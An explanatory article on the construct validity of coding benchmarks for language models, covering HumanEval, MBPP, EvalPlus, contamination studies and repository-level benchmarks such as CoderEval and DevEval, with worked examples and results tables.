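# Why self-contained coding benchmarks overstate how well language models perform on real repositories

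## What coding benchmarks measure and what construct validity means

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests for checking the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models, scoring each model by the share of tasks it solves. Many of the best-known tasks are synthetic, meaning that someone wrote them for the benchmark instead of taking them from a working project. They tend to be short, and models now solve nearly all of them. Models have often done much worse on code from working projects. In the 2025 RealClassEval experiments, they scored 84–89% on code written for a benchmark and 25–34% on code from real software.

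How much that difference matters depends on how people interpret the score. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well it will handle a codebase the company has built over ten years, not how well it solves puzzles. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of people. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

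### The parts of a program

Some vocabulary first. Here is part of a program, in the language Python, for a shop that sends invoices.

```python
def add_tax(price, rate):
    return round(price * (1 + rate), 2)

class Invoice:
    rate = 0.20
    def __init__(self, prices):
        self.prices = prices
    def total(self):
        return add_tax(sum(self.prices), self.rate)

class ExportInvoice(Invoice):
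    rate = 0.0

def test_add_tax():
    assert add_tax(100, 0.20) == 120
```

The first two lines define a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. `add_tax` takes a price and a tax rate and returns the price with tax. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, so an `Invoice` holds a list of prices and has a function, `total`, that adds them up. The only line in the definition of `ExportInvoice` sets the tax rate to zero, and the class gets everything else from `Invoice` through inheritance. The last two lines are a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. The test fails if `add_tax(100, 0.20)` returns anything other than 120.

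To print an invoice as a PDF, the shop's programmers would call a library, a collection of ready-made code that other people maintain. To put invoices on a website, they would probably use a framework, which instead runs the site and calls their code at set moments, so their code must have the names and structure that the framework requires. The repository is the whole stored project, with its files, tests, settings and history of changes.

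One sentence of instruction is enough for a language model to write `add_tax`. This is a self-contained task, because the prompt holds everything needed to solve it. `total` uses `add_tax` and `rate`, which are elsewhere in the file, and a model that hasn't been shown those lines can only guess their names. Outside code that a piece of code must use is a dependency, and a function that relies on code from elsewhere in its project, or from third-party libraries, is a non-standalone function. In the extreme case, `ExportInvoice`, the right answer is two lines long, and nearly all of the difficulty is in knowing what `Invoice` already does.

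A model's repository context is the surrounding code that it receives or can look up. A model that answers in one pass has only the code in its prompt. A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit them and run programs over many steps, so it can find `Invoice`. The same model may therefore fail at `ExportInvoice` when answering in one pass but complete it easily as an agent.

### HumanEval and MBPP

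Two benchmarks from the summer of 2021 set the pattern for self-contained tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced one of them, HumanEval, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. It has 164 Python problems covering language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, some of which Chen and colleagues compare to easy job interview questions. For each problem, the model sees the function's name, its inputs and a docstring (a short description in English, generally with an example or two), and has to write the body. The code counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

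The first problem in the set gives a fair idea of the rest. The model must write a function, `has_close_elements`, that decides whether any two numbers in a list lie closer together than some threshold. BigCode's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack*, the documentation of a later extension to six programming languages, includes all seven hidden tests:

| Numbers in the list | Threshold | Correct answer |
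|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 | 0.3 | True |
| the same list | 0.05 | False |
| 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.95 | True |
| the same list | 0.8 | False |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 0.1 | True |
| 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 1.0 | True |
| the same list | 0.5 | False |

The reference solution, the human-written code that the benchmark treats as correct, compares every pair of numbers using the absolute difference between them. BigCode also supplies a version with a deliberate bug, which keeps the sign of the difference. Subtracting a larger number from a smaller one then gives a negative result, which is below any of these thresholds, so the buggy function returns "True" on every test. This is correct for four of the seven tests, so its test pass rate, the share of individual tests passed, is 57%. Under HumanEval's rule, which requires an attempt to pass every test, it scores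 zero. Some of the studies of larger programs report the test pass rate and others apply HumanEval's rule, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

The seven tests also include no empty list and no negative numbers, so code that fails on either would still pass. Gaps like these have inflated HumanEval scores.

The other benchmark is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues built at Google and described in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems, each with a problem statement (usually one sentence), a function that solves it and three tests. A typical problem asks for the smallest number missing from a sorted list. The instructions required code that runs by itself, so the problems lack dependencies by design. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5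 and a maximum of 50. When Austin and colleagues tagged a random 100 of the problems, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists. Unlike HumanEval's prompts, theirs included all three tests, so the model was given every test its code had to pass.

### Counting successes: pass@k

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce working code on one attempt and broken code on the next. The standard score is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes every test, averaged over all tasks. Most later studies report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

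One could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts at each task and seeing whether any worked, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible set of k attempts. The top counts the sets made up entirely of failures. What remains after the subtraction is the share of sets with at least one success in them.

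Say a model makes n = 10 attempts at a task and c = 3 are correct. For k = 1, the fraction of selections containing only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 ways to choose five out of the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Using the 30% success rate to compute 1 − 0.7⁵ instead gives about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. They used n = 200 in their experiments.

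The score rises from 0.30 to 0.92 without any change in the model. Pass@5 describes someone who can make five attempts and then reliably identify a correct one. That is trivial with the hidden tests, but without them it may be most of the work. In 2021, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. When it made 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. The headline MBPP result, 59.6% for Google's largest model, also counts a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed, so it isn't comparable to a pass@1 figure.

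### From a score to an ability

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what researchers should check before publishing a psychological test. Its main new idea was construct validity, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One example is anxiety, which psychologists cannot observe directly and so infer from things they can observe.

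In their main example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the psychologist reports only this correlation, there is nothing to dispute beyond the conditions of the study. But if the psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations matter. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Ruling that out would require showing, for instance, that X correlates with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness but not with the students' vocational aims.

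The ability to program is a construct in this sense. When a model solves 150 of the 164 problems, the claim that it can program is an interpretation that the result alone does not establish.

Forty years later, Messick concluded in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to test scores, not of the test itself. Discussions of benchmarks often miss this point. HumanEval, for example, can be judged valid or invalid only with respect to a specific claim based on its scores.

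Messick treated construct validity as a single judgment that draws on several kinds of evidence. Three kinds matter most for code, and a benchmark can have strong evidence of one kind but weak evidence of another.

Cronbach and Meehl say that content validity is established by showing that a test's items are a sample of the universe the investigator cares about. If that universe is professional programming, it includes reading other people's code, extending classes, working inside frameworks and hunting for bugs. MBPP's items are short problems that crowdworkers thought of. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still cover too little. Realistic benchmarks can also cover too little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that measures how well models resolve reported issues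 in a repository, which offers only weak evidence about how well they would move a system to new technology, repair a broken build or develop a feature over a long period.

Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions resemble real ones. A HumanEval prompt is a single docstring with no surrounding code. A programmer on the invoice project would have the other files open, could run the tests and could ask a colleague whether "total" includes shipping. Ecological validity is separate from coverage. A benchmark of a hundred real bug reports from a single charting library, with the full repository attached, would closely resemble real work but cover only a narrow part of it.

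A test has predictive validity if its score forecasts a later outcome, even if the test looks nothing like that outcome. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because the score predicts something the employer does care about. To check HumanEval's predictive validity, one could rank ten models by score, have each work on the invoice repository for a month, and see whether the order held. If it did, HumanEval would be useful for choosing between models, however artificial its problems look, but its scores would not show how well a model would perform on the repository. The best model might solve 95% of the small problems and a third of the real ones, with the ranking intact. And when every model scores close to the maximum, there is hardly any ranking to predict from.

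Evidence of this last kind is scarce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment, and argues that the two remain disconnected. Comparing a new benchmark with an established one is easier. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 benchmarks and 53 models, observes that hardly any benchmark has been validated, so agreement between two of them may only mean that they share a fault.

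### How a test goes wrong

Messick names two threats to construct validity and thinks both occur, to some degree, in every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that a test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, if no task in a benchmark has a dependency, a model that handles dependencies badly loses no marks for it.

The second is that the score depends on something other than the ability, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can push scores up or down. In his example of a score pushed up, a musician in a sight-reading exam happens to get a piece they have practised for years. The equivalent for language models is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that a model can then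 reach an unrealistic score by memorising. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already contained solutions to problems from one popular programming contest. Writing new problems could only prevent contamination in models trained before HumanEval's release, because afterwards its answers could end up in anyone's training data.

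A test can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to measure. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that requires needlessly difficult reading. In the coding benchmark MBPP, some problems were vague, such as one that asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle", and others had tests that didn't match the description. Austin and colleagues cleaned up a subset by hand. On 100 of these problems, their model scored 63% with the original versions and 79% with the edited ones. Most of that 16-point difference presumably had little to do with programming skill.

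The line between what is relevant to the skill being tested and what is irrelevant is presumably hard to draw. Working programmers receive vague requests all the time, and coping with them is arguably part of the job. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", especially for broad abilities assessed through lifelike tasks. The same dispute arises over benchmarks made from real repositories, where a hidden test may require a detail that the task description never mentioned.

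An easy test can still be valid. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They think contamination has probably raised its scores over time, but they still judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". HumanEval is similar. Chen and colleagues presented it as a test of writing standalone Python functions from docstrings, and a model that scores high without having seen the answers probably can do that. A low score is informative too, since a model that cannot find two close numbers in a list is unlikely to manage an invoicing system. The problem comes when scores are used to support larger claims. Harder standalone puzzles would not fix this, because they would leave out dependencies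 too.

### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues also give the best overview of current practice. They started with 46,114 papers published since 2018 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered the same questions about what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored them.

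Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Constructed tasks, which exist only for the test, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used nothing else. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target. This figure counts papers that offered any evidence, however weak, so it may overstate how many benchmarks were shown to be valid.

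These numbers apply to programming only to a limited extent. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks, about 25, concerned code generation. One reviewer classified most of the papers alone, and where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some prominent coding benchmarks. The reviewers' example of a complete real-world task is a coding task, writing a database query from a question and a description of the database. The prompt contains everything needed for that task, but such self-contained work is a small part of what programmers do.

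A more recent and narrower study, *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026), suggests that construct validity is still a problem in the newest coding benchmarks. It examined the nine benchmarks in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the leading models of October 2026. All nine test agents, and most use real repositories. Eight had enough documentation to analyse, but the researchers found an explicit statement of the ability being measured for only two. For the other six they had to infer a label, such as "software development capability". Five of the eight rely on a pass rate alone. Berndt and colleagues add that such weaknesses do not prove any benchmark invalid. They argue that passing tests is evidence that an agent can implement a change, but little evidence that it can understand requirements,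 design a system, review code or maintain it.

### The inference in three steps

People who buy a model because of its benchmark score usually leave their reasoning unstated. They infer from a high score on self-contained tasks that the model can program, and then that it will be reliable in a working project.

The first step can fail if weak tests or leaked answers produced the score. The second step goes from a record to a construct. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls the distance between the two a "meaning gap" and describes how it widens as a model's makers generalise from a benchmark result to a claim about capability, which the wider public then amplifies. The third step would need support even if the second were sound. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends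 when the hidden tests pass. In a working project, somebody also has to work out what the task is, and then review, release and maintain the change after the tests pass.

A low score on real repositories sometimes refutes the whole chain directly, but it can have other explanations. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of the same thing disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second, or the assumption that there was one thing to measure. A model that gets 90% on small functions and 30% on repository code may lack a skill that the small functions didn't require, or it may have been unable to see the files it needed. The repository benchmark may also be rejecting good code. Only experiments that change one of these factors at a time can distinguish between the explanations.

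## Hand-written function tasks: HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval and MBPP scores can overstate a model's ability even on self-contained functions, because weak tests may accept incorrect code or the model's training data may have included the answers. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024.

### Wrong programs that pass

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark. HumanEval+, which was made with EvalPlus, keeps HumanEval's 164 problems but has about 80 times as many tests, an average of 764 per problem.

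To make the tests, the researchers first gave ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and some of the original test inputs, and asked it for difficult new ones. This produced about 30 inputs per problem. ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write hundreds more, so a simple program generated them by making small changes to existing inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting or repeating an item in a list. It could then change the results again. An hour of this produced about 1,000 more inputs per problem. Some inputs made no sense for the task, such as a negative number where the problem assumes a positive one. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote down the conditions that a valid input must meet, and the system discarded any input that broke them. They then ran the evaluated model's code and the reference solution on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the model's code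 failed.

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer was essentially this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The second line of the body sorts the elements. The last line then undoes the sorting by turning the list into a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order anyway, as they did in every original test, so the function passed. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6.

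With EvalPlus's extra tests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Later papers tend to quote a larger drop. For example, *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports that EvalPlus reduced pass@k by 19.3–28.9%. Those are the largest drops among 26 models, 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100, measured as a share of the original score. By the same measure, GPT-4's pass@1 fell by about 14%, or 12 percentage points.

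The models' ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+, though by only two and six problems respectively.

The choice of test inputs mattered more than the number of tests. Liu and colleagues also made a small version with about 16 tests per problem, choosing the ones that were best at catching mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, so those few tests accounted for most of the fall. The researchers also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had caught.

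### Answers in the training data

Adding tests to a benchmark does not address answers that have leaked into training data. To find out how many had leaked, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training datasets, the Pile and the Stack. They then examined Pythia and CodeGen-NL, which were trained on the Pile, and StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack.

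For each reference solution, a program slid a window of the same length through the training code, one character at a time. At each position, it counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and converted the count into a similarity score from 0 to 100. A copy with different variable names would score too low on this measure, so the researchers also ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares the structure of two programs and ignores names. They kept the higher of the two scores. A score of 100 counted as a solution the model had seen, while programs that scored around 70 had little in common.

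By this measure, the Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of those in MBPP's 500-problem test set. The Pile contained 12.2% and 3.6%, respectively. The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by searching for matching text.

Riddell and colleagues then ranked the problems by how closely the training data resembled their solutions, using the average of the ten best matches, and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. These are the results for the largest version of each model:

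| Model | Benchmark | Solved, most similar tenth | Solved, least similar tenth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | MBPP | 72.0% | 22.0% | 50.0 |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | HumanEval | 75.0% | 31.3% | 43.7 |
| Pythia-12B | MBPP | 40.0% | 8.0% | 32.0 |
| Pythia-12B | HumanEval | 56.3% | 0.0% | 56.3 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | MBPP | 48.0% | 6.0% | 42.0 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | HumanEval | 62.5% | 0.0% | 62.5 |

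The gaps are very large, but a tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems, so the biggest gap is the difference between solving ten problems and solving none. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the gaps as a sign that scores on benchmarks that have long been online "measure exposure as much as capability".

The gaps alone can't establish that, because problems whose solutions resemble existing code also tend to be easy. Easy problems have short, obvious solutions, and programmers write short, obvious functions all the time. HumanEval's perfect matches include `return x + y` and `return len(string)`, which a model would presumably get right even if the benchmark had never leaked. Some of the matches are also spurious. Dolos gave a perfect score to two functions, one that finds the last digit of a number and one that doubles a number. If the most similar tenth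 is mostly easy problems, a model will do better on it without having memorised anything.

Riddell and colleagues used MBPP to check whether models scored higher on problems they had seen in training only because those problems were easier. The Stack, on which StarCoderBase was trained, contained solutions to 104 of the problems, and only 2 of those solutions were also in the Pile. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 problems and 33.8% of the rest. If the 104 were simply easier, CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, should have done well on them too, but it solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. Exposure therefore seems to have helped StarCoderBase a great deal. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, where the gaps are widest, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

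The effect on a model's overall score is smaller than the gaps suggest, because most problems had no perfect match. Removing the problems with perfect matches lowered StarCoderBase's score from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval. The other two models lost between 1 and 6 points. These drops may overstate the effect, since some of the removed problems were just easy, or understate it, since the search covered only part of the training data and used only one correct solution per problem. Outsiders cannot repeat the search for models whose training data is secret.

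### Reusing one's own function

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original problems and adds to them. In HumanEval Pro, the model gets an original HumanEval problem and a harder one, and must use its solution to the first to solve the second. For instance, after writing `has_close_elements`, it might have to count how many lists in a collection contain two numbers that are close together.

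The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 drafted the new problems, along with solutions and test inputs. The researchers ran the solutions to get the expected outputs and fixed any errors. Only 64% of the drafted solutions for HumanEval Pro were correct in the first round, and it took three rounds to reach 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 96.2% on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval Pro, though the main results table in the HumanEval Pro paper lists its HumanEval score as 97.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on HumanEval and 75.0% on HumanEval Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.1% and 72.6%.

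These tasks also require the model to build on existing code. It has to track what its first function takes and returns, and call it correctly. Most failures were wrong answers, and the next most common were undefined names. Calling an earlier function is a small step towards working with dependencies, but this one is about as easy as a dependency gets, since the model has just written it. The tasks are still self-contained and involve nobody else's code.

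It is hard to say how much of the 20-point fall comes from reuse. Yu and colleagues told DeepSeek to make the new problems more complex than the old ones, so some of the fall is probably due to extra difficulty. They could have separated the two effects by giving the model a correct first function, or by setting equally hard problems that don't build on earlier ones, but they did neither. The unfamiliar format also played a part. When the prompt included one worked example, o1-mini's score rose to 84.8%, which recovers 8.6 of the 20 points.

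When the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained further to follow instructions, most of its improvement on HumanEval did not carry over to HumanEval Pro, whose problems are built from HumanEval's. Its HumanEval score rose by 26.8 points, from 65.9% to 92.7%, but its HumanEval Pro score rose by only 8.5 points, from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Weak tests and contamination make scores inaccurate, which better tests and new problems could in principle fix. But even an accurate score of 100% would not show whether a model could complete a task like `ExportInvoice`, because no HumanEval or MBPP problem depends on code outside its prompt.

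### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

AI companies have largely stopped using HumanEval and MBPP. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), the coding benchmarks that appeared most often at the leading model launches of 2026 were Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which both test agents.

Academic researchers still use the original HumanEval far more often than the EvalPlus versions, which have stronger tests. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, nearly all from 2024 or later. The original HumanEval appears in 85 of them and the EvalPlus versions in 19.

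Kadam also tested current models. The table gives pass@1 for four of them on HumanEval+, on problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026 (later than any of the models' training data), and on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are set in real repositories. The models answered the HumanEval+ and contest problems in one pass and worked on DeepSWE as agents.

| Model | HumanEval+ | New contest problems | DeepSWE |
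|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2% | 23.0% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, are 0.3 points apart on HumanEval+, which is about half a problem. On DeepSWE they are 60 points apart. They are also 42 points apart on the contest problems, which are self-contained like those in HumanEval+. So a large part of the reason HumanEval+ barely separates the two models must be that its problems are too easy or too familiar, not just that they lack a repository.

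When Gemma 4 31B had to plan each program before writing it, and an automatic ranking picked the best of four attempts, its HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 85.6%, but its score on the new contests didn't fall. One would expect this if the model had memorised answers and the new prompt disrupted its recall. But a model at 96% also has far more room to fall than to rise. Kadam considers both explanations possible and can't tell which is right.

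Either way, HumanEval can no longer rank the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give it as an example of a saturated benchmark, meaning one where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. Its small size makes this worse. The usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n problems is

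√(s(1 − s) / n)

For a score of 96% on 164 problems, this comes to 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is 2.2 points, so they would have to be about 4 points apart before the difference was significant at the usual 95% level. A model at 96% only has 4 points left to gain. (Comparing the models problem by problem would be somewhat more sensitive.)

*EvalSafetyGap* suggests that a saturated benchmark may still be useful as a coarse filter, and HumanEval+ does separate a model that scores 81% from one that scores 96%. But gpt-oss-120b ranks last of the four models on HumanEval+ and second on DeepSWE, although the bottom three models on DeepSWE are within 8 points of each other.

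The best argument for keeping HumanEval and MBPP is that they take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. A full run of HumanEval requires 164 short answers and tests that run without a surrounding project, while DeepSWE requires a working copy of each project and a complete agent run for every task. The older benchmarks also have results going back to 2021, so Kadam keeps HumanEval+ to connect new results with earlier work. Saturation doesn't necessarily make a benchmark bad, since Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation means the task is more or less solved. Much of the rise in HumanEval scores since 2021 is surely real progress at writing short functions.

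This makes them reasonable for a quick check on a small model or one still in training, where a collapse in the score would show that something had gone badly wrong. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Kadam further trained Gemma 4 31B in three different ways, each meant to improve its code quality. All three versions scored 8 to 11 points lower than the original on HumanEval+ but stayed within half a point of it on the new contest problems.

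## Functions that depend on the rest of a project: CoderEval, DevEval and REPOCOD

Most functions in working projects rely on code defined outside the function. Two research teams counted these functions and built benchmarks that include them. Models score far lower on these benchmarks than on HumanEval, though dependencies explain only part of the gap.

### How common dependencies are

*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 100 most popular Java and 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. More than 70% of the functions were non-standalone, meaning that they used something defined outside the function that did not come with the language. To count them, the researchers listed everything that comes with each language and the names of all the libraries on the main public package sites. Their program then recorded what each source file defined and searched every function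 for names defined outside it.

In *DevEval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) counted functions in a larger sample, all of it in Python. They downloaded the 50 projects with the most GitHub stars in each of ten popular topics on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Of the more than a million functions in these 500 projects, 73.8% were non-standalone.

The two figures are close, but they don't measure quite the same thing. CoderEval counts a function that calls a third-party library as non-standalone, while DevEval counts only dependencies on code from the same project. Under CoderEval's definition, 167 of its 230 Python tasks are non-standalone (the number follows from the published scores), while Li and colleagues count 146. The DevEval figure would therefore be higher than 73.8% if it included third-party libraries. However, the 73.8% is for the full million functions, which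 seem to include trivial ones, since only 590,365 remained after the researchers removed empty functions and functions that just set up an object.

The average non-standalone function in the 500 projects has 3.22 dependencies. About 42% of dependencies are intra-class, meaning that the function uses code from its own class, as `total` uses `self.rate` in the invoice program. Another 29% are intra-file, like `add_tax`, which is outside the class but in the same file. The other 30% are cross-file. So a model given only the current file has access to about 70% of the dependencies.

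### Six levels of dependency

CoderEval has 230 Python tasks from 43 projects and 230 Java tasks from 10. In each task, the model gets a function's name, inputs and description, and has to write the body. CoderEval sorts the tasks into six levels by how far outside the function the code it uses is located. An example of each level follows, with CoderEval's name for the level in brackets.

```python
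# 1. Built-in functions only (self-contained)
def cheapest(prices):
    return min(prices)

# 2. Standard library (slib-runnable)
def file_size(path):
    return os.path.getsize(path)

# 3. Third-party library (plib-runnable)
def fetch_rates(url):
    return requests.get(url).json()

# 4. Same class (class-runnable)
def is_taxed(self):
    return self.rate > 0

# 5. Same file (file-runnable)
def total(self):
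    return add_tax(sum(self.prices), self.rate)

# 6. Another file in the project (project-runnable)
def save_pdf(invoice):
    return render_pdf(invoice.total())
```

The `os` library comes with Python, `requests` is a public package that programmers install separately, and `render_pdf` would be in another of the shop's files. A function's level depends on its most distant dependency. `total` uses `self.rate` from its own class, but it also uses `add_tax`, so it belongs to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 count as standalone.

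Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo version) and two much smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. None of them saw any of the surrounding code. These are ChatGPT's pass@1 scores, with task counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Level | Python tasks | Python pass@1 | Java tasks | Java pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions only | 35 | 52.3% | 55 | 61.8% |
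| Standard library | 28 | 15.4% | 25 | 71.6% |
| Third-party library | 21 | 21.4% | 6, with "same file" | 0% |
| Same class | 55 | 8.7% | 100 | 22.4% |
| Same file | 68 | 21.0% | 6, with "third-party library" | 0% |
| Another file | 23 | 9.6% | 44 | 16.1% |

ChatGPT solved 35.9% of the standalone Python functions and 15.5% of the non-standalone ones. In Java, the figures were 64.9% and 19.7%. The smaller models scored lower, and they also did worse on non-standalone functions than on standalone ones.

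The Python scores don't fall steadily with each level. ChatGPT did no better on functions that use the standard library than on non-standalone functions, so its whole advantage on standalone Python code comes from the 35 tasks that need only built-in functions. The Java scores separate standalone from non-standalone functions much more clearly, apart from the two zeros, which come from levels with six tasks combined.

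Real code isn't harder in every respect. Given ten attempts per task, CodeGen solved 23.5% of CoderEval's Python tasks and 22.8% of HumanEval, and PanGu-Coder solved 27.4% and 22.7%. The researchers attribute this to HumanEval's problems being more algorithmic, while standalone functions in real projects often do something simple, such as converting a number to text. Only ChatGPT did much worse on the real code, solving 30.0% of the CoderEval tasks and 73.0% of HumanEval.

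CoderEval also excludes functions with ten or more references to outside code, because the researchers thought models would fail at anything that complicated. Its scores on non-standalone functions may therefore overstate how well models perform on real projects.

### What happens when the model can see the file

DevEval's tasks come with their full repositories, so researchers can choose how much of the project to show a model. The first version had 2,690 tasks. In May 2024, Li and colleagues released a revised version with 1,874 tasks from 117 projects, and 73% of those tasks are non-standalone. Of the dependencies, 38% are intra-class, 32% intra-file and 30% cross-file, which is close to the mix in the 500 projects.

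They tested eight models, and GPT-4 Turbo did best. With only the function's signature and a description, it solved 17.4% of the tasks. When it could also see the code above the missing function in the same file, it solved 47.4%, and with the code below as well, 53.0%. (The paper gives the model's HumanEval score as 88.4% in one place and 80% in another.)

Li and colleagues also report GPT-4's results for non-standalone functions separately. The overall scores and the 27/73 split then determine roughly what it must have scored on the standalone ones:

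| Type of function | No context | Rest of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Non-standalone | 11.0% | 53.6% |
| Standalone (calculated) | about 35% | about 52% |
| All | 17.4% | 53.0% |

A model without context can sometimes guess the names of the project's functions, since programmers tend to choose predictable ones such as `send_request`. Without context, GPT-4's code included about 17% of the dependencies that the reference solutions used, compared with 71% when it could see the file.

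A model may fail to use the right function even when it is in the prompt. In one task, from a library for Amazon's cloud services, the reference solution calls a function named `connect`. GPT-3.5 had `connect` in its prompt but called `create_connection`, which doesn't exist. Li and colleagues suspect that long prompts assembled from several files are part of the cause.

More recent models still do badly without context. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three models on CoderEval's Python tasks and on DevEval, comparing a bare prompt with DyCoder, their system for finding useful code in the repository. DyCoder has the language model choose a few functions that look relevant, read them, and follow their calls to other functions for up to ten steps. It also adds functions whose text resembles the description of the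 function to be written. One DevEval task was to write a function that splits a file path into parts, which required the existing function `normpath`. A search for similar text missed `normpath`, but DyCoder found it.

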